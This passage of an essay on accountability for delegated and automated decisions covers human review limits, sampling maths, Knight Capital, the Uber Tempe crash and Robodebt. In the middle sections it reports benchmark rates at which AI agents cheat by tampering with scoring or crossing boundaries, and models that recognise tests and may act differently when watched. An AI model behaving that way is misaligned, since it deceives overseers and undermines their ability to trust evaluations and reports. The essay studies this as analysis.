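In earlier experiments, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, 2019) used a social dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. According to *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019), 1,225 volunteers took part in computerised versions involving self-driving vehicles, and they cooperated more when they programmed the vehicles in advance than when they drove themselves. De Melo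 and colleagues conclude that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less noticeable, so people give more thought to the common good.

Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that he had expected the opposite, because earlier research on human intermediaries suggested that people become more selfish when they act through a representative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result. Groups that had to contribute to avoid a shared loss cooperated and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and machines.

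These findings are compatible with those of Köbis and colleagues. Deciding in advance distances people from the moment of action, which may weaken the temptation to grab a reward, so a driver who would cut in when she is late may program her car to give way. It may also weaken the discomfort of telling a lie, so a participant who would not report a false six may still turn a dial that produces one. However, the experiments measured different behaviour, and nobody has shown that a single mechanism explains both results.

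If the head of the research group tells the assistant to keep her calendar clear, it may turn away her students even though she never wrote "turn away my students". A vague instruction can therefore be convenient for her as well as risky, since it gives her an excuse afterwards. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. An explicit rule is more likely to make her notice what she is asking for, and it gives a student something definite to challenge.

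### How often agents keep to limits

Even a clear limit is useful only if the agent keeps to it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The test thus covers some norms that people would take for granted as well as explicit rules.

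OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports further rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A principal's choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of her instructions.

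Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be 55% if each run carried that risk independently. At 4.1%, it would be over 98%. Real rates should be lower, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat and most everyday tasks probably offer less of one. A model that nearly always cheats in one kind of situation would be easier to guard against than one that cheats a little everywhere, but the average rate does not distinguish between them.

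Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Because they share a model, Mythos may cheat on ordinary tasks about as often as Fable.

An agent that obeys a ban on cheating can still misunderstand its job. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, the model also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

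Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a review in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, the review linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, test results understate how often the model would break limits in real use.

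Prohibitions reduce cheating but don't end it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security exercises with no warning against cheating, a short warning, or a long one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the long one. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to other methods, as one would expect if a list of prohibitions is an incomplete contract. The models' task in these exercises is to find a way around barriers, so the exercises may bring out more cheating than office work would.

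### What can be specified well enough

People can specify some tasks well enough in advance, such as converting a thousand files to a new format. A program that the agent cannot access can compare each new file with the old one, and a mistake does little harm if the agent works on copies. An emergency brake is also suitable, because only a few measurements matter. Instructions can nearly cover what Wood's tank hunter will meet at night in an empty grid square, but not in a town, where soldiers may surrender and a bus may carry different passengers on each trip. Even a simple task needs sound software. In 2012, a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars.

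Each of these tasks has a measure of success that captures nearly everything the principal wants and that the agent cannot tamper with. The most important limits can also be set as permissions, so they don't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. Difficulty matters less than one might expect. An agent can safely search for a very hard mathematical proof if a separate program checks every step, whereas declining a meeting tactfully is easy for most people but very hard to specify.

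Instructions are much less reliable when the goal contains a standard such as "fair", "sound" or "good reason", because the standard's meaning depends on facts that emerge during the task. Examples include the rescue of the simulation and decisions about late applications and which students get a meeting. Better models will handle more of these cases well, perhaps most of them. But the principal still won't have decided the cases beforehand, so she cannot say that her instructions controlled them.

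Many jobs contain both kinds of task, and the principal can often separate them. The head of the group could let the assistant confirm meetings within fixed hours, give it no access to manuscripts, and have it hold every refusal to a student for her to approve at the end of the day. She would deliberately leave a gap in her instructions and fill it when she knows more. This works better than hoping the assistant will ask, since Huang and colleagues estimated that answering their agents' questions would have closed few of the gaps.

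She will not find every gap that way. If her instructions suit 99% of messages and the assistant handles 2,000 a week, 20 messages a week fall outside them. Most of those will probably be harmless, such as an invitation addressed to her predecessor. She cannot know in advance which ones are not, and she can infer little about the next week from one in which all 20 turn out well.

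## Can checking afterwards catch harm in time?

The head of the research group would worry less about messages that fall outside her instructions if she could find the harmful ones and correct them. That depends on how many messages she can read, how likely those are to include a harmful one, and how much harm the assistant does before she finds it.

### More actions than anyone can review

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) offers a simple model of how much people can review. Its example is programmers who approve changes written by coding agents. Decisions that need approval arrive at a rate *G*, and a person can verify them at a rate *H*. Verifying a decision means working out what it does, why, and how it could go wrong.

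Suppose the mail assistant takes 40 actions an hour and each takes three minutes to check. Then *G* is 40 and *H* is 20, so every hour of the assistant's work needs two hours of review. If the head did nothing but review for an eight-hour day, she would still have 160 actions left to check, which is another full day's work. A colleague could check half of the day's actions, but a second assistant would require two more colleagues.

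Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when *G* far exceeds *H*, approval continues as a ritual. The reviewer still has the authority to approve, and her name goes on the record, but she no longer understands what she is approving. If nobody else has both the authority and the understanding, they call the result a "responsibility vacuum". This can happen even when everyone follows the procedure, and the records don't show it because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the change.

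Romanchuk and Bondar say that review suddenly stops working altogether once the time available for each decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it. Whether this happens depends on how the reviewer spends her time. If she gives each of the 40 actions 90 seconds, she may understand none of them, but if she reads every other action properly, she understands half. Romanchuk and Bondar rule out the second option by assuming that she must approve every decision individually, which someone who reads a log afterwards usually doesn't have to do.

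### Do more automated checks make review worse?

Software teams often respond to a failure by adding automated checks. These can confirm that a program builds and passes its existing tests, but not that the tests are good enough or that the change does what anyone wanted. Some checks don't even run the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of one that looks for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's own report.

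Some argue that extra checks can make human review worse. A busy reviewer relies on the evidence that is quickest to read, so she looks at the row of green ticks for passed checks instead of the code. Over time, her colleagues come to expect that pace, and reading the code stops being a normal part of the job.

This is plausible, but worse review doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 10 of them, so 10 get through. The team then adds checks that stop 12 of the 20, and the reviewers relax and catch only one of the remaining eight. Seven faults now get through instead of 10, even though the reviewers are much less effective. If the checks had stopped only six faults and the relaxed reviewers had caught two more, 12 would have got through. Extra checks increase the number of missed faults only when the number reviewers catch falls by more than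 the number the checks stop.

Romanchuk and Bondar also assume that checks don't increase what a reviewer can handle. A reliable check that halved her work would let her review each action in 90 seconds and keep up with all 40. They could reply that her employer would then run more agents, as many employers probably would. But adding agents more slowly would solve the problem as well as using fewer checks would.

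They present no measurements of their own. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands is relevant because Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 89% of them, while the testers refused 13.6%. Even if the check had made the testers stop paying attention altogether, it would have prevented far more than they did. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic built the check to block such commands. The result is little evidence of how well the check would catch a change that looks harmless but does the wrong thing.

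Romanchuk and Bondar's point about responsibility still holds, because even a check that is more accurate than the reviewer may leave nobody able to explain why a particular change was acceptable. They see three options. An organisation can slow its agents to a pace people can follow, which gives up much of the benefit. It can make somebody responsible for a batch of decisions or the whole system, and accept that some individual mistakes will get through. Or it can let the system decide and treat any harm as the organisation's liability, which they admit still leaves nobody responsible for individual decisions. The second option resembles what Baum and colleagues ask of the head when she looks for patterns in a week of refusals.

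### What a sample can find

If the head cannot read everything, she can read a random sample. Let *p* be the share of actions that are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen action is sound is 1 − *p*. If faults occur independently, the chance that all *n* actions in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that the sample contains at least one fault is therefore

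1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With one fault per 1,000 actions, *p* is 0.001, and the formula gives these results:

| Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one fault | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 26% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 150 hours |

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault at least once, a reviewer needs to check roughly three divided by the fault rate. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions would therefore take about 30,000 checks, or most of a person's working year. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the reviewer can be fairly confident only that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just under that, an assistant that sends 2,000 messages a week could still make nearly two bad mistakes in that time.

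The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she noticed only 13.6% of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, she would need about 22,000 checks to reach 95% confidence. A message that leaks a secret may look ordinary to someone who doesn't know the secret. When a model can recognise that someone is testing it, its observed behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

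She can improve her chances by choosing which messages to read. Suppose a tenth of the messages have attachments, and those messages contain nine tenths of the faults. The fault rate among messages with attachments is then nine in 1,000, and if she checks 300 of them, she has a 93% chance of finding at least one fault. But she needs to know where the faults are likely to be, and she will miss the tenth of faults that are in messages without attachments. Checking a small random sample of those messages as well would give her some protection if she is wrong about the attachments.

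Software faults are often correlated, which can make them easier or harder to find by sampling. If an update makes the assistant misread every date, checking five messages may be enough to reveal the fault. If the fault affects only messages in Portuguese, a random sample of 300 may include no Portuguese messages. A person who knows how the system works can check one message in each language instead of 300 at random.

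Finding a fault in a sample doesn't undo the other faults. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 messages a week, one in 1,000 has a fault, and the head spends three hours a week reading 60 of them. On average, she will take nearly 17 weeks to find her first fault, and by then the assistant will have made about 33.

### What delay costs

When a system repeats the same error at a steady pace, the harm is

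*harm* = *rate of wrong actions* × *loss per action* × *time to detection*.

If the assistant gives the wrong seminar date to four people an hour, and each mistake wastes €25 of somebody's time, the harm grows by €100 an hour. It reaches €800 if the head notices the error after an eight-hour day, and €4,000 if she notices after a 40-hour week. If the assistant worked ten times faster, the harm would increase as much as if the head took ten times longer to notice.

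The term "detection" is slightly misleading here, because once a problem is noticed, somebody still has to work out what is happening and stop it. The trading firm Knight Capital lost a very large sum in 2012 even though senior staff saw almost at once that something was wrong.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the markets. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of its findings.

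The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

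At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts. Staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading started, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

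Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it automatically. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. And because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

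Knight Capital's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the error continued. Other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

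Human supervisors would have had little time to limit Knight's losses. Its unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate they would have exceeded the account's $2 million limit in under a second. If losses grew evenly, even a trader who understood the problem within one minute would have been too late to avoid losing roughly $10 million. Knight's staff could have intervened at much lower cost in the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening bell.

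Several of the precautions the SEC lists were simple. A second person could have checked all eight servers, with no need for sampling. Knight could have treated the emails as warnings, or tested Power Peg again after moving the counter. It also needed clear instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without them, staff tried to find the cause of the problem before stopping it.

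Knight had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons. Checking afterwards found the fault, but the correction was too narrow to prevent the next failure.

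### Controls before and during trading

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after that year's flash crash. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

The Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market, rather than just display a warning. The controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible ranges of price and size, or look like duplicates.

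The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It also requires a limit on how many times an automated strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must disable it until a designated person switches it back on.

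| Stage | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order reaches the market | Reject orders over credit or capital limits, outside price or size limits, or apparently duplicated | Test the algorithm; block orders outside limits on price, value or volume; limit the number of messages |
| During trading | Send immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds; disable strategies that repeat too often; be able to cancel all unexecuted orders |
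| Afterwards | Review the controls at least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Check completed trading and assess the firm's compliance every year |

The order of these controls matters. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 before even an alert that arrived after five seconds. A kill function cancels pending orders, but it can't reverse completed trades. The repeat limit is better suited to a runaway program, because the software stops by itself and a person then has as long as she needs to investigate.

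Recent inspections suggest that firms are better at installing such limits than at managing them. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms subject to the British version of RTS 6. All ten had adequate controls on orders before trading, and many blocked bad orders before they left the firm's servers. But some had outdated policies, no documented procedure for installing new algorithms, or tests that covered too few market conditions. At some, a few staff had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA required two of the firms to attest that they were making progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

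European supervisors have found much the same. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reports that a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators found that most EU investment firms had built in pre-trade controls. The review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. But national regulators had been supervising the controls differently, so ESMA (2026) issued guidance to make their supervision more consistent, including on testing and on trading systems that firms buy from others.

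A limit also gives no protection if it is set badly. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or exempted certain types of order from their price controls. Others relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, or couldn't document the yearly review. Some lacked adequate procedures for raising a limit during the day and returning it to normal afterwards. FINRA doesn't report how many firms had each problem.

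Firms also use "soft" blocks, which hold a suspicious order until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends that employees write down why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This is sensible because a soft block is an approval prompt, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

### Attention in practice

In studying its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that testers' attention declined over a session. It also found that about 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users were probably working where a mistake could do little damage, while others had presumably grown tired of approving prompts.

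Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

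Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of human supervision. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

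That interpretation is reasonable, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more harm prevented. Users who have turned off approvals have to interrupt the agent to correct it, because they can't refuse an action as users who approve each one can. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons mostly suggest that users were trying to get the work finished.

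People were also less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. Anthropic looked at individual actions its customers' agents took with tools, such as running a command or sending a message. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

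All these figures describe Anthropic's customers and date from before August 2026, when the company made the automated check the default in Claude Code for most of its plans. Many users now see far fewer prompts. They may give the remaining ones more attention or get out of the habit of reading them.

### How much a reviewer adds

A person's presence in a process doesn't reveal how much she influences its results. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring her influence by how well somebody who knew only the machine's output could predict the final decision. Her influence ranges from none, if the prediction would be perfect, to total, if the machine's output gives no clue to the decision.

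Their measure uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. Where *Z* is the final decision and *Y* is everything the machine contributes, the human share is

entropy of *Z* once *Y* is known ÷ entropy of *Z*.

Suppose software recommends half of all applicants for a grant, and a reviewer overrules 5% of its approvals and 5% of its rejections. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the final decision has one bit of entropy, the same as a coin toss. Once the recommendation is known, about 0.29 bits remain, so the reviewer's share of the uncertainty is 29%. If she overrules only 1%, her share falls to 8%.

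Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon whose software classifies objects as targets or non-targets before an operator makes the final choice. They assume the operator knows how good the software is and uses its advice as well as possible. If the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two apart, her share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero, even though she can overrule the software every time. Her share is larger if she and the software's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

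People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found in an experiment that participants' measured share was usually close to the theoretical value, and that they judged their own contribution quite accurately. So a reviewer who usually agrees with good software may have learned, correctly, that it is better at the task than she is, and isn't necessarily showing automation bias. That is a weaker excuse for the testers who approved clearly dangerous commands.

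The measure has a serious limitation for preventing harm, because it counts how much influence a person has over decisions and ignores whether the decisions are good. A reviewer who decided every grant by tossing a coin would score 100%. The measure also assumes that the people and the machine don't change over time, and it leaves out how long a decision takes. In the model, a person who must approve each shot can have the same share of influence as one who can only veto it, even though the person with the veto may run out of time to use it.

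The number of errors a reviewer catches that the machine would have missed is a more direct measure of what she adds. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 143, but the check had also blocked all but six of those. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer would add more if she looked for something different, such as whether the agent was doing the right job.

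### Harm that can be undone

Late detection matters much less when somebody can reverse the action. If the assistant books the wrong room, the head can change the booking and apologise. But she can't undo the leak of an unpublished manuscript once a rival has read it.

Many cases lie between these. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back those it had sold, but only at market prices, and the difference cost it nearly half a billion dollars. Delay can also make a reversible mistake permanent. A deleted file can be recovered only until its backup expires, perhaps after 30 days. A student whose meeting the assistant declined can have another on Monday, but that is too late if her thesis was due over the weekend.

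It therefore makes sense to focus limited attention on actions that nobody can reverse. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, such as payments. Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by its customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. If that share applied to an assistant taking 40 actions an hour, a person would have to check about one action every three hours, and review time would fall from two hours to about one minute for each hour the assistant works.

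There are reasons to be careful with this figure. Anthropic used its own model to classify each action separately, so the figure does not account for how actions combined. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore old versions of their work. Irreversible actions can also do a great deal of harm even when they are rare.

The figure is least helpful for a mail assistant, because much of what the assistant does is send email, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The head could hold every message for review before it leaves, but then she would be back to reading 40 an hour. If she held only those with attachments, and these were one in twenty, she would spend six minutes an hour checking two messages. But messages like the two to the flatmates would still go out unreviewed.

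## Who has answered for harm in practice?

Sooner or later some harm gets past both the instructions and the review. Matthias predicted that for some of this harm it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. A handful of well-documented cases make it possible to check what happened instead. They can end in four ways:

- **Nobody answers.** The victim bears the loss, and no one pays or explains.
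- **The wrong person answers.** Blame falls on somebody who had little control, while people who had more escape it.
- **An organisation pays without explaining.** The victim gets money but never learns why the harm happened.
- **The responsible designers answer.** The people who decided how the system would work, including the managers who approved it, explain their choices and face consequences.

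A case can also move from one outcome to another over the years, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

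The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. After that second it was too late to stop, and Uber had set the system not to brake hard if this would only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because Volvo's and Uber's radars might interfere with each other.

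All this left Vasquez as the last safeguard. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and a phone in the car was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. According to Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, so by their account too she was not watching the road.

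Uber had made a lapse like this more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times.

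Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber before. Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor in her case replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

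Herzberg's family reached a settlement with Uber shortly after the crash. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reported that, a year later, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith still hoped Uber would apologise publicly and explain what had gone wrong. The NTSB provided the detailed explanation twenty months after the death. US law bars such reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so a family that sued would have had to prove much of it again.

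### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the force.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments they relied on gave them false information. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

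Elish also describes how the rules can produce this result. For certification, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after that is by definition the pilot's failure, even though research shows that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that has been flying for hours. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the plane. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

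The person closest to an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. Elish adds that by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software.

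Elish used the Tempe crash as an example of the idea before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the final report makes it a less clear one. Vasquez had enough time to act and was breaking a rule she knew, so blaming her was not a mistake in the way that blaming a Therac-25 technician would have been.

The safety driver had less say than anyone else at Uber in how the car worked, yet she is the only person a court convicted. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the poor monitoring that sets in when a machine seldom fails. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have planned for it. The case is best described as a partial crumple zone, because she deserved blame but carried nearly all of it.

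Commentators do not even agree about what kind of car it was. The industry's scale of automation runs from zero to five. At level two the driver must watch the road constantly, while at level three she may look away until the car asks for help. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, puts the Uber car at level two in theory and thinks Vasquez treated it as level three. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies it as level three and asks whether anyone could fairly expect her to respond instantly. The NTSB wrote that Uber was aiming for level four. Uber's own instructions to its operators were clear enough to make this matter little for Vasquez, but an ordinary buyer would have no such instructions. (Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves the blame for driving to the company, though only for cars that no longer need someone to watch them.)

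Surveys suggest that the public does not automatically blame the human either. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. In one, people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated. In another, people still held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they expected them to foresee possible harm. This second finding is close to Porter's argument that responsibility goes back to the decision to delegate.

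### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The department took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which needed no artificial intelligence. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and treats her as having hidden that income while she was on benefits. Before the scheme, officials had checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the scheme,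 people like her had to find old payslips and prove that they owed nothing.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a particularly bad case of system-level bureaucracy. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

People checked the Robodebt scheme after the fact and found the fault early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down debts based on income averaging in numerous cases, and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. Yet the scheme continued until November 2019. The department did not appeal the tribunal's decisions, and because the tribunal did not publish them, each affected only the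 person who had complained. Government lawyers had also advised in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. Officials therefore had both the knowledge and the control that the traditional account of responsibility requires.

In 2020 the government settled a class action without admitting liability. It refunded or cancelled the debts and added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 per person if divided equally among those affected. After the Royal Commission revealed internal documents that the claimants had not seen, their lawyers went back to court. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

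That explanation took a great deal of effort to get. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote that it had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other documents. *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022) has a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". The software was perhaps the easiest part to explain, since anyone can follow the arithmetic, but it was hard to find out who had known that it was wrong.

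The Commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that it also referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, but put their names in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Those who had already left could not be disciplined. The people responsible for designing Robodebt still came closer to answering for the harm than those in the other cases, though it took a change of government and an inquiry that could compel witnesses.

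### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Parents who had made a small mistake or could not document a small payment often had to return a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

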